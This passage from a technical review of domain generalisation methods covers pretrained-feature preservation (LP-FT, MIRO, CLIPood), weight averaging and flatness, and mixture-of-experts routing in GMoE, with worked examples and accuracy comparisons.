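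They also measured the distortion directly on one dataset of animal photographs. Fine-tuning moved the features of source images by 0.0188 on average and those of target images by 0.0167, a modest difference in the predicted direction. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001.

LP-FT mostly loses its advantage on the DomainBed datasets. *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that LP-FT scored 63.3 per cent with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, 0.9 points below ERM. The theory behind LP-FT assumes good pretrained features and a target that lies largely outside the directions the source covers. Training on several domains at once may leave fewer such directions, and ImageNet features may represent doodles and infographics too poorly to be worth preserving unchanged.

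### Penalties that hold on to pretrained features

MIRO, the method that Cha and colleagues propose in the same paper, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained network throughout fine-tuning and penalises the loss of information about its features. They start from an imaginary "oracle" network that works in every domain, and try to maximise the mutual information between its features and those of the trained network, meaning how much one set reveals about the other. Since nobody has the oracle, the pretrained network stands in for it. In the version they use, the loss becomes

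$$L_{\text{MIRO}}=L_{\text{ERM}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log|\Sigma|+(z^0-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z^0-z)\Big]$$

Here z⁰ is the pretrained network's feature vector for an image, z is the current one, and Σ is a diagonal matrix with one learned variance per feature. MIRO applies the penalty at several depths of the network.

The variances allow some features to change more than others. If a feature's mean squared change is D, the variance that minimises the penalty is also D, and the feature then adds ln D + 1 to the penalty. Increasing D from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the penalty as much as increasing it from 1 to 2, so the same increase in D is penalised more in features that have changed less. In practice, the learned variances were larger in layers closer to the output, with early layers staying close to their pretrained state and later ones adapting to the task.

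With a ResNet-50, MIRO scored 65.9 per cent and ERM 64.2. With CLIP's vision transformer, the scores were 73.7 and 61.1, a gain of 12.6 points. How strongly to protect the pretrained features depends on how useful they are. Stronger protection, set by a larger λ, helped with CLIP but hurt with the ImageNet backbone, most clearly when the target was cartoons or sketches.

MIRO adds less to well-run fine-tuning than the 12.6 points suggest. In *CLIPood*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same kind of CLIP model with ERM but started with a better final layer. CLIP can turn a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a text embedding, a list of numbers that it can compare with its embedding of an image. With these text embeddings as the initial final layer, ERM scored 76.7 per cent, three points above MIRO's published result. This fits Kumar and colleagues' theory, in which fine-tuning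 with a poor initial final layer damages the pretrained features.

CLIPood goes further and keeps the text embeddings fixed. It fine-tunes only the image network, with this loss for an image of class y:

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp\big(S(I,T_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_c\exp\big([S(I,T_c)+\lambda\,(1-S(T_y,T_c))]/\tau\big)}$$

S is cosine similarity, I is the image embedding, T_c is the text embedding of class c, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates the classes. The λ term sets a wider margin between classes that are further apart in meaning. With λ = 0.3, if "dog" and "wolf" had a similarity of 0.9 and "dog" and "guitar" 0.6, the margins would be 0.03 and 0.12. The loss therefore corrects a network more strongly for confusing a dog with a guitar than for confusing it with a wolf.

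CLIPood also averages weights, but it uses a U-shaped Beta distribution to emphasise the early weights, which retain pretrained knowledge, and the late weights, which have adapted to the task. The first and last tenths of training together supply about 41 per cent of the average, compared with 20 per cent in a plain mean. CLIPood reached 78.6 per cent, 1.9 points above the stronger ERM baseline. It lost half a point on TerraIncognita and gained on the other four datasets.

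### A newer optimiser, and the gains side by side

Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, introduce GENIE, a new optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). The ratio in the title is the expected fall in loss on fresh data after one training step, divided by the fall on the data used for that step. If the loss falls by 0.008 on fresh data and by 0.010 on the training data, the ratio is 0.8. GENIE rescales each weight's update so that a few weights with large but noisy gradients don't dominate. It also adds noise and randomly skips some updates.

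The ratio is defined using fresh data from the same distribution as the training data. It therefore measures ordinary generalisation, and its usefulness for new domains has to be tested. With a ResNet-50, GENIE scored 66.9 per cent, against 63.3 for ERM with Adam, the usual optimiser. The paper reports the relative gain, 5.69 per cent. Cho and colleagues took the Adam score from earlier work. It includes an unusually low 44.4 on TerraIncognita, where other reruns of ERM reach 48, but GENIE's 52.0 is still clearly higher.

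The middle column of the next table gives each method's gain over the ERM score in the same paper. Those ERM scores range from 63.3 to 64.2 per cent. LP-FT's gain comes from the MIRO paper. The last column comes from *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024), where the methods were all run on one backbone, a public version of CLIP with a ViT-B/16, and ERM scored 65.5 per cent. All figures are in points, averaged over the five datasets.

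| Method | Gain with ResNet-50 | Gain with public CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.6 | – |
| SAGM | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| SWAD | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| MPA | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| LP-FT | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| MIRO | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| CLIPood | – | 12.6 |
| GENIE | 3.6 | – |

With the stronger pretrained network, the gain from SAGM hardly changes, while the gains from weight averaging more than double. A likely reason is that an average that includes early weights stays close to the pretrained ones, so it protects pretrained features much as MIRO does. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings without retuning them for this backbone. All the methods do far worse on images that pretraining covered poorly.

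### Does flatness cause the gain?

Averaging clearly works, but researchers dispute whether flatness is the reason. Cha and colleagues argue in the SWAD paper that it is. They moved the weights of trained PACS networks in random directions and found that the loss rose least for SWAD. They also tested CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from two others. CutMix improved accuracy on new images from the source domains by a point, about as much as SWAD did, but it lowered target accuracy by 1.5 points, while SWAD raised it by 1.8. A better fit to the source domains is therefore not enough to explain SWAD's gain.

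Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that the target loss is at most the highest source loss within a given distance of the weights, plus a term for the difference between domains and a term for limited data. For a loss between 0 and 1, the domain term reaches 1 when source and target have no images in common. Photographs and pencil sketches have almost none in common, so the bound allows almost any target loss, however flat the minimum.

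Sharpness also depends on which weights a network uses to compute its function, so two networks with identical target accuracy can differ in sharpness. In the two-layer example, v = 1 with b₁ = b₂ = 1 gives the same output for every input as v = 10 with b₁ = b₂ = 0.1. But for the source input (1, 0), the curvature of the squared loss with respect to b₁, used here as the measure of sharpness, is 2 in the first case and 200 in the second.

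SAM optimises for flatness directly, but its results don't fit the flatness account well. Its gain on PACS was not statistically significant in Cha and colleagues' test, and SWAD combined with SAM scored 65.5 per cent, compared with 66.9 for SWAD alone. They suspect that SAM makes the weights along the training path too similar for averaging to help. If so, the variety of the averaged weights matters as well as the flatness of the resulting solution. Cho and colleagues also consider flatness insufficient, because SAM had a poor one-step ratio on VLCS.

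Arpit and colleagues instead attribute the gain to reduced variance. A single network's expected target loss is the loss of the average prediction over many training runs, plus a penalty for how far individual runs stray from that average. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, removes much of that penalty. Their ensemble of ordinary ERM networks scored 66.8 per cent, about the same as weight averaging, even though its members sit in separate minima and nothing made those minima flat. Averaging weights within one run can have a similar effect. In the one-weight example, averaging would also help in the sharp valley, where weights of 0.9 and 1.1 each have a source loss of 0.18 and their mean has a loss of 0.10.

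However, the two explanations overlap. Averaging weights approximates averaging predictions only if the network's outputs change almost linearly with the weights across the region being averaged. Arpit and colleagues checked this and found that the curvature terms were close to zero. This is also a kind of flatness, though in the outputs and not necessarily in the loss.

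## How does routing to experts work, and why might it help?

A mixture of experts sends different images or patches through different sub-networks, so no single set of weights has to suit every input. This could raise OOD accuracy if the experts specialise in features that persist across domains, such as an elephant's trunk. The main theory in its favour depends on a strong assumption about the target images, and studies of trained experts only partly support it.

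### From separate models to sparse layers

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced routing to experts in 1991 under the name "adaptive mixtures of local experts". Each expert was a small model, and all of them ran on every input. A gating network, now called a router, weighted each expert according to the input. Cui, Liu and Chen (2026) note in *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* that the router tended to assign similar inputs to the same expert, which then had only a simple local rule to learn.

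*Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) traces the later development of mixtures of experts. In 2013, Eigen and colleagues turned the mixture into a layer inside a deep network. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues simplified the layer by making it sparse, so the router picks a few experts for each input and the others do no computation. A network can then have many more weights with little extra computation per input, which made sparse layers popular in large language models.

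V-MoE brought sparse layers to vision transformers in 2021, using 32 experts and pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. LIMoE extended the approach to images and text together. Both were designed for scale. Li and colleagues, whose mixture-of-experts paper supplied the red ellipses, adapted these designs for domain generalisation.

### One patch through four experts

In a vision transformer, the sparse layer takes the place of the feed-forward network. If x is the list of numbers for one patch, a layer with N experts computes

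$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}G_i(x)\,E_i(x),\qquad G(x)=\mathrm{TOP}_k\big(\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)\big)$$

E_i is expert i, a small feed-forward network. Each row of the router's matrix W produces one expert's score for the patch. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and TOP_k keeps the k largest weights and sets the others to zero.

Suppose the patch is x = (2, 1), there are four experts, and k is 2. All the numbers here are invented, and real patches have hundreds of features.

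| Expert | Row of W | Score | Softmax weight | Weight after top-2 | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.644 | 0.644 | (1.0, −0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.237 | 0.237 | (0.2, 1.0) |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.087 | 0 | not computed |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.032 | 0 | not computed |

The layer's output is 0.644 × (1.0, −0.5) + 0.237 × (0.2, 1.0) = (0.69, −0.09). The transformer adds this to the original patch, which becomes (2.69, 0.91). Some versions first rescale the two remaining weights to add up to one, which here would make them 0.73 and 0.27.

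When the model trains on this patch, the classification loss changes the weights of experts 1 and 2 but not those of experts 3 and 4. Experts come to differ because they learn from different patches. Training each expert on only some patches also causes the main problems with sparse layers. An expert may get too few patches to learn anything, or may later receive patches unlike any it has learned from.

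The cut-off also makes the layer unstable. If the two experts closest to the cut-off score 0.50 and 0.48, a tiny change in the patch can swap one for the other. Li and colleagues therefore add random noise to the router, with a standard deviation of 1/N. With six experts, independent noise of that size would reverse the order of these two scores 47 per cent of the time, so borderline patches would train both experts.

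### Collapse and load balancing

Without a correction, a router tends to send most patches to a few experts. An expert that happens to do well early receives more patches, improves faster and so receives still more. The usual remedy is an extra loss that penalises uneven use of the experts.

Li and colleagues use two such losses. The importance loss adds up each expert's weights over a batch of images and compares the totals:

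$$L_{\text{imp}}=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the totals}}{\text{mean of the totals}}\right)^2$$

If four experts have totals of 70, 20, 5 and 5, the loss is 1.14. It falls to 0.02 if the totals are 30, 25, 25 and 20, and to zero if they are equal.

Equal totals can still hide an idle expert. In an example from the paper, four experts have these scores for three patches, and the router picks only the best expert for each:

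| Patch | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4 |

Every column adds up to 1.2, yet expert 2 never wins. The load loss corrects this by comparing how often the router selects each expert. A plain count has no useful gradient, so the loss uses the probability that an expert would make the cut if only its own noise were drawn again. For an expert that scores 0.4 when the cut-off is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/6, this probability is 27 per cent. The full training loss is

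$$L=L_{\text{ERM}}+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,(L_{\text{imp}}+L_{\text{load}})$$

The two added balancing losses do not refer to domains, so they are not a loss redesign in the sense of IRM or CORAL. They also can't prevent the experts from dividing the images by style. Suppose each batch has equal numbers of cartoons, photographs and sketches, and each style is routed to its own two of the six experts. Every expert then takes an equal share of the load and both losses are close to zero, but a fourth style has no expert of its own.

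Leaving some experts unused may be harmless. Chen and colleagues trained eight experts on artificial data with four clusters. At first the router sent about 2,000 of the 16,000 examples to each expert. By the end, four experts each received exactly one cluster, about 4,000 examples. Test accuracy was 100 per cent even though the other four received none.

### When a mixture beats a single network

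Chen and colleagues also prove that a mixture can learn a task that a single network can't, if the single network adds up separate contributions from each patch of an image. For example, beak shape might determine the label for seabirds and tail length the label for songbirds, with both beak and tail visible in every picture. In a picture of a seabird, the tail is as conspicuous as the beak but irrelevant to the label. The single network can't discount it, and will get at least 12.5 per cent of test examples wrong. A mixture can first recognise the kind of bird and then apply the right rule, and its error falls almost to zero.

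The proof also shows why experts with the same architecture come to specialise in different clusters. They start with different random weights, so each is slightly better suited to one cluster. Early in training, the router spreads the examples almost evenly, and each expert improves fastest on the cluster it was better suited to at the start. The router then learns to recognise the clusters and match them to experts.

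On real images, the benefit depended on the task. A mixture of four ResNet-18 networks scored 95.3 per cent and a single network 95.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. When the task was to tell whether a photograph had been turned by 30 degrees, the mixture scored 92.6 per cent and the single network 88.2. Chen and colleagues attribute the mixture's advantage to the clusters in the second task, where each kind of object may need its own rule for judging rotation.

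Both experiments used test images from the same distribution as the training images, so they do not show that experts help in a new domain. The 12.5 per cent limit also does not apply to an ordinary vision transformer, because attention lets one patch change how the network processes another.

### The design of GMoE

Li and colleagues build their Generalizable Mixture-of-Experts (GMoE) from an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-S/16, which has 12 blocks, each with an attention step and a feed-forward network. In blocks 8 and 10, they replace the feed-forward network with six experts and a router that selects two of them for each patch. The experts begin as copies of the pretrained network they replace, and only the router starts from random weights. The change raises the number of parameters from 21.7 to 33.8 million, but the computation per image only from 4.6 to 4.8 billion operations.

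Using six experts is a compromise. V-MoE could train 32 because ImageNet-21K is so large. Domain-generalisation datasets are usually ten to a hundred times smaller, and each expert learns from only some of the patches.

Sparse transformers often have experts in every second block. Li and colleagues argue that putting them in late blocks is better for domain generalisation, because rules about visual attributes such as trunks and tusks need features that take many layers to build. In their tests, placing experts only in the two late blocks raised average accuracy over the five standard datasets by about seven points compared with placing them in every second block.

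Pretraining may also explain this gap. At the start of training, a random router gives each of six experts a weight of about one sixth. If the layer follows its formula literally, it keeps two of these weights, so its output is only about a third of what the pretrained network produced. Shrinking the output this way in six blocks would disrupt the pretrained features much more than doing so in two. The result may therefore depend as much on preserving those features as on the level at which visual parts appear.

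### The cosine router and drawing style

GMoE's router compares directions instead of taking plain dot products. Expert i's score for a patch x, before the softmax, is

$$s_i(x)=\frac{e_i\cdot Px}{\tau\,\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert Px\rVert}$$

P is a learned matrix that maps the patch x to a new vector, e_i is a learned vector for expert i, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the router separates the experts. Apart from τ, the score is the cosine of the angle between e_i and Px. Li and colleagues think of the vectors e_i as a codebook of visual attributes, with one entry for each kind of part.

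A linear router might sort patches by drawing style, which is the reason given for avoiding it. A patch showing a clipart elephant's trunk probably resembles other clipart patches more than it resembles a trunk in a photograph. A router that groups similar patches could then produce an expert on clipart when an expert on trunks would be more useful.

The cosine formula addresses this only partly. Dividing by the length of Px scales every expert's score equally, so it can change the weights but not which experts are selected, whereas dividing by the length of e_i can change the selection. For a projected patch of (0.6, 0.8), an expert with the vector (3, 0) has a dot product of 1.8 and one with (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 1.0, but their cosines are 0.6 and 1.0. The cosine router therefore prevents an expert from being selected just because its vector is long. If a change of style changes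 the patch vector's direction, the cosine changes too, unless P learns to discard the style.

The measured gains don't fit the argument about drawing style very well. With experts in the late blocks, the cosine router beat the linear one by an average of 0.8 points in Li and colleagues' tests. Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Statistical Advantages of Perturbing Cosine Router in Mixture of Experts* (2024) and found a gain of 1.3 points. Both teams saw the largest improvement on TerraIncognita, which contains only photographs, although its cameras differ in background and lighting, and a linear router might sort patches by those. In the repeat, the cosine router scored 2.4 points below the linear one when PACS sketches were the target.

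Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a redundancy in the cosine router, where doubling the vector e_i changes none of the scores, can make individual experts very hard to recover from data. In the worst case, the error in estimating an expert shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of the number of examples. If that power is one, halving the error requires squaring the number of examples. Adding a small constant to each of the two lengths in the formula removes the redundancy, and halving the error for typical experts then requires sixteen times as many examples.

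With this change, average accuracy rose from 66.7 to 68.4 per cent. However, the 66.7 per cent for the original cosine router is 1.2 points below the score Li and colleagues published, so the gain over the published model is only about 0.4 points. The theory also doesn't directly predict a gain in accuracy, because the mixture's overall predictions improve equally fast with both routers and only the recovery of individual experts differs.

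### Why structure might matter: Theorem 1

Li and colleagues base GMoE on algorithmic alignment, a theory of how well a network's structure suits a task. It starts by splitting the correct rule f into n simpler steps f₁ to f_n and pairing each step with one module of the network, N₁ to N_n. The alignment value is

$$\text{Alignment}=n\cdot\max_i\,M(f_i,N_i,\epsilon,\delta)$$

M is the number of examples that module N_i needs to learn step f_i with an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The fit is measured by multiplying the number of modules by the largest M, and a lower value means a better fit. If three modules need 1,000, 4,000 and 2,000 examples, the value is 3 × 4,000 = 12,000.

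Theorem 1 applies this to domain shift. Suppose two rules both fit the source labels perfectly, but one is invariant and the other relies on a spurious correlation. For a network trained with ERM, Li and colleagues prove that:

1. if the alignment value for the invariant rule is no larger than the number of training images, the network will be accurate on nearly all target images;
2. if the alignment value for the spurious rule is no larger than that number, the network will be wrong on nearly all of them.

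If there are 20,000 training images, and the value is 12,000 for the invariant rule and 30,000 for the spurious one, only the first condition holds. If both values were below 20,000, both conditions would hold and their conclusions would contradict each other. Li and colleagues avoid this by requiring a smaller error ε, which raises both values until only one condition holds. In effect, the network learns whichever rule its structure can fit with fewer examples.

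An experiment illustrated the theorem with artificial inputs of ten patches each. One cue was a single bright pixel at a fixed position, and the other was a pattern that could fill any patch. Both cues predicted the label perfectly in training. A fully connected network, which has separate weights for every position, relied on the pixel, while a convolutional network, which applies the same filter to every patch, relied on the pattern. Each network failed completely when the cue it relied on became misleading.

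When the cues were noisy but about equally reliable, the fully connected network still preferred the pixel, even where using both could have improved its accuracy. When one cue was much more reliable, the network began by using the pixel but could switch later in training. A network's structure therefore favours one rule early in training, but the data can override that preference.

Li and colleagues use the theorem to explain why vision transformers often generalise better than convolutional networks. They cite work that links attention to shape and convolution to texture, and argue that shape is the invariant cue on datasets such as DomainNet. Burgert and colleagues complicate this explanation with evidence that a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, depends on local shape.

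### Why experts might suit object parts: Theorem 2

Theorem 2 concerns rules of the form "if the patch shows a tooth, apply a test for curved outlines; if it shows skin, apply a test for colour". A sparse layer has the same form, since the router checks the condition and an expert applies the test. Li and colleagues prove that if the layer has N experts and the router selects one per patch, its alignment value for such rules is N + 1 times the number of examples that its hardest module needs.

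Suppose a rule has four branches, each of which takes 1,000 examples to learn alone, and the router needs 500. Suppose also that one network needs 3,000 examples to learn two branches and 10,000 to learn all four. These invented numbers give:

| Experts | Examples for the hardest module | Alignment value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 3 × 3,000 = 9,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 |
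| 8 | 1,000 | 9 × 1,000 = 9,000 |

The value falls as long as adding experts simplifies each one's task, then rises again. When there are fewer experts than branches, the best arrangement assigns similar branches to the same expert. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the same expert should process similar visual parts, such as left and right wings.

Together the theorems suggest that experts help if the invariant rule consists of conditions about object parts. But misleading rules can have the same form, which leaves a gap in the argument. "If the patch shows grass, add evidence for a cow" suits a sparse layer as well as a rule about tusks does. By Theorem 1, a structure that makes the grass rule easier to learn could make the network less robust. Li and colleagues' argument that the invariant rule is about parts relies on examples such as the dictionary definition of an elephant, which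 mentions large ears, tusks and a trunk.

The count of examples is also too high because it assumes that every expert learns from the whole training set. When a balanced router selects two of six experts for each patch, each expert receives only a third of the patches. The underlying theory also assumes that the modules learn one after another, with correct answers supplied for the intermediate steps. Li and colleagues accept that this is impractical, but they point to earlier experiments in which ordinary training followed the same pattern.

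### Are the target's features within range?

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on the assumption, described earlier, that the source features cover those of the target. Let s be the features after the first part of the network. The assumption is that, for every possible s,

$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(s)}{p_{\text{source}}(s)}\le C$$

for some constant C that doesn't grow with the number of training images. Any mistake is then at most C times as common in the target as in the sources. If C is 5 and a network departs from the invariant rule on 1 per cent of source images, it does so on at most 5 per cent of target images. If the target has features that never occur in the sources, no finite C exists and the guarantee disappears.

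Even with complete overlap, C can be too large to be useful. Suppose one feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both domains, but its mean is 0 in the sources and 1 in the target. The ratio at feature value s is then exp(s − ½), which is 12 at s = 3 and grows without limit. Here the large ratios come from rare extreme values, which a slightly weaker guarantee could ignore. With many features, the ratio can be large even for typical images. If ten independent features all shift in this way, it is about 150 for a typical target image, so a mistake on 0.1 per cent of source images could affect about 15 per cent of target images.

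Li and colleagues defend the assumption with their example of a doodled elephant, and add that pretraining makes it more plausible by separating an image's features. But GMoE does badly on quickdraw, the doodle domain. The cosine-router version scored 17.4 per cent there in Nguyen and colleagues' tests after training on the other five domains, and a GMoE that Li and colleagues trained only on paintings scored 5.3 per cent. These scores make quickdraw a poor example of a domain that the sources cover well, though they don't prove that features are missing, because the network may have learned a spurious rule instead.

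### What the experts specialise in

To check whether experts divide the work by object part, Li and colleagues built CUB-DG from a set of bird photographs. It has 47,152 images of 200 species in four styles: the original photographs and three artificial repaintings. The dataset marks the positions of 15 body parts, such as the beak, left wing and right leg. Li and colleagues trained GMoE on these images, then recorded which expert the router ranked first for each of the nine patches closest to each part.

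The results fit the prediction that similar parts share an expert. The left and right wings went to the same expert, and so did the two legs, although the network was trained without part labels. Two other experts mostly received background. When Li and colleagues compared one picture in all four styles, the same region usually went to the same expert, which suggests that the router was not simply sorting by style.

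Simpler explanations are possible. Left and right wings look alike, so a router that grouped patches by appearance alone would also put them together. Repainting a picture keeps every part in the same place, and a vision transformer has information about each patch's position, so position could explain some of the agreement between styles. The tally of parts also used training images, so it does not test how the router treats an unfamiliar style.

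Recording where patches go also doesn't directly show what the experts do with them. *Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) studied both the routing and what the experts do with their inputs. It trained convolutional mixtures with 4, 8 or 16 experts on 100,000 unlabelled photographs. The router sent each whole image, rather than each patch, to two experts. Most experts received mainly animals or mainly inanimate objects and, judging by routing alone, some seemed to specialise in trucks or birds.

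Tangtartharakul and Storrs also bypassed the router and ran every test image through every expert to find which images produced the strongest output. One expert that had seemed to prefer deer turned out to respond to grainy, finely detailed pictures of many kinds. No expert's output strength was linearly related to the router's score for the image.

They then tried to predict both quantities from 66 properties that people use when judging how similar objects are, such as "animal-related" or "metallic". In a model with four experts, these properties explained 42 to 54 per cent of the variation in the router's scores but only 13 to 20 per cent of the variation in the experts' outputs. For one expert, "animal-related" best predicted routing, while "fine-grained pattern" best predicted output. All four experts separated the object categories about equally well, so the ability to recognise animals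 was not confined to one expert.

The division between living and non-living things remained the main one among the experts across ten training runs with different random starts, and with 8 and 16 experts. It is much coarser than the division into wings and beaks that GMoE's theory requires, though the comparison is loose because these networks trained without class labels and routed whole images. The analysis also ran every image through every expert, including images the router would never have sent there, and an expert's response to those may be partly accidental.

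### When a patch goes to the wrong expert

Specialisation becomes a disadvantage if the router makes mistakes in a new domain. Suppose that, in photographs, one expert learns to process feathered wings and another blank sky. A wing in a pencil sketch is mostly white paper, so the router may send it to the sky expert, which has never been trained on wings. An ordinary router has to send even an unfamiliar patch to some expert, because its softmax weights always add up to one before the cut-off.

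GMoE's design limits the damage from routing a patch to the wrong expert. Each expert began as a copy of a general pretrained layer, and the patch keeps its original features because the transformer adds the expert's output to them. Misrouting can happen in only two of the twelve blocks, because the others have no experts.

Theory suggests that sending an input to the wrong expert can greatly increase the risk of error when experts specialise strongly. In Chen and colleagues' proof, each expert soon has almost no error on its own cluster but a substantial error rate on all the others. Their router avoids this problem by learning to recognise the clusters, but the proof only covers test examples from the same clusters as the training examples.

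Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, provide a measure of the cost in vision. They trained one object detector on daytime driving photographs and another on night-time ones, then froze both and trained a router to weight their predictions. The table gives precision on a 100-point scale for the smallest detector:

| Test images | Day expert | Night expert | Mixture | One detector trained on day and night |
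|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 46.5 | 32.6 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Night | 34.9 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 45.8 |
| Dawn or dusk | 45.0 | 34.6 | 45.5 | 45.9 |
| Time of day not recorded | 56.3 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 69.3 |

Using only the wrong expert would lower the score by 14 points by day and 8 by night. On dawn and dusk images, which neither the experts nor the router had trained on, the mixture scored slightly above the better expert, so there is no sign of serious misrouting there. Twilight is an easy case, since it lies between the two training domains and the day expert performs well on it.

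The results were weaker on images with no recorded time of day. With the smallest detector, the mixture scored nine points below the single detector trained on both day and night images. With two other detectors, it scored 1.2 and 1.9 points below its day expert alone. This could be because the router gave the night expert too much weight, or because of how the experts' overlapping boxes were merged.

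The other evidence on misrouting comes from language models. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) argue that load balancing gives every expert enough inputs but doesn't make it competent on those that would normally go to other experts. Their training method puts more weight on experts with high losses. When they deliberately sent words to experts the router ranked below its top choices, the resulting increase in loss was 4.3 per cent smaller than with standard training, a modest gain in robustness.

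Averaging several routers may also protect against routing mistakes, because each router's mistake counts for less. If one router gives two experts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.6 and 0.4. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, tested up to 32 routers with small networks on two image datasets and two tables of numerical data. Extra routers lowered the validation loss on three of the four tasks, with little gain beyond about 16. The largest reduction, about 10 per cent, was on bicycle-rental data. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller, and on photographs of house numbers only the first router helped consistently.

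Veselý and Jitaru doubt that such gains justify the extra computation. They also validated on held-out examples from the same datasets, so the benefit under domain shift is unknown. Averaging routers cancels only the errors they don't share, and routers trained on the same photographs might all send the pencil-drawn wing to the sky expert.

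## How much accuracy do experts add?

In the main test of GMoE, experts raised average OOD accuracy by 2.5 points over the same vision transformer without them. More than half of that gain came from one dataset, TerraIncognita, and most reruns by other teams found a smaller gain. On CLIP backbones with frozen weights, small trained add-ons account for most of the improvement over full fine-tuning. Dividing the add-ons into experts raises accuracy by another 0.2 to 1.5 points.

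### The transformer's share and the experts' share

Li and colleagues compared GMoE mainly with methods that use a ResNet-50, so its lead over them includes the effect of a different backbone. They also trained a plain ViT-S/16 with ERM, which separates the effect of the backbone from that of the experts. The table gives their OOD accuracies in per cent, with settings chosen on source images.

| Model | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
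|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ERM | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| ViT-S with ERM | 86.2 | 79.7 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 65.5 |
| GMoE with ERM | 88.1 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 67.9 |
| ResNet-50 with SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |

GMoE scores 4.1 points above the ResNet-50 with ERM. The transformer adds 1.7 of those points and the experts 2.5 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). TerraIncognita has a large effect on this breakdown. The plain transformer scores 5.2 points below the ResNet-50 there, and the experts then add 6.5. This is the experts' largest gain, but most of it makes up for the transformer's weakness on that dataset. On the other four datasets, the transformer adds 3.4 points on average and the experts about 1.5.

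SWAD, which averages weights along a training run, comes within 1.1 points of GMoE while keeping the older backbone. It ties with GMoE on PACS and beats it on TerraIncognita.

Part of the apparent backbone effect on DomainNet comes from longer training. The ResNet-50 scored 41.2 per cent after 5,000 steps, whereas the two transformer scores are from runs of 15,000. After 5,000 steps, the plain ViT-S scored 42.4 per cent and GMoE 44.6. At equal training length, the transformer therefore adds 1.2 points instead of 6.1, and the experts add 2.2. The experts' gain is about 1.5 points after 15,000 steps, so it changes much less with training length than the transformer's.

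The rest of the transformer's advantage may come from how the backbones were pretrained. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with stronger augmentation and for 600 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 300 for the ViT-S. With ERM, this ResNet-50 averaged 65.9 per cent and the plain ViT-S 65.4. Li and colleagues conclude that both transformer models still outperform the improved ResNet-50, but on average only GMoE does, by 2.1 points. On TerraIncognita, the improved ResNet-50 beat even GMoE, with 49.9 per cent. When they trained the improved ResNet-50 with Fishr, a loss that matches gradient variances across domains, its average rose to 66.9.

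The experts' own contribution holds up better in the paper's other tests. With leave-one-domain-out validation, the plain ViT-S averaged 65.0 per cent and GMoE 67.2. Experts also helped on three further datasets:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | GMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVIRO (computer-generated pictures of car back seats, with ten car models as domains) | 85.7 | 89.6 | 90.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
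| FMoW | 40.6 | 44.8 | 46.6 |

On both Camelyon17 and TerraIncognita, the plain transformer was less accurate than the ResNet-50, and adding experts raised its accuracy above the ResNet-50's. Two datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but both contain photographs of real scenes or tissue, with none of the drawings and paintings that serve as examples in GMoE's theory.

Two other results in the paper are weak evidence of what experts add, because neither includes a plain transformer for comparison and either gain could come mostly from the backbone. A larger GMoE built on ViT-B/16 averaged 69.7 per cent over the five standard datasets. On CUB-DG, the repainted bird photographs, GMoE averaged 74.5 per cent, compared with 59.6 per cent for a ResNet-50 with ERM.

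### A copying error among the baselines

Li and colleagues list identical scores and standard errors for DANN and CORAL on three datasets. The scores are 68.6 per cent on OfficeHome, 46.4 on TerraIncognita and 41.8 on DomainNet. DomainBed's first release gives these scores for CORAL but 65.4, 48.4 and 38.4 for DANN, so somebody evidently copied CORAL's numbers into DANN's row.

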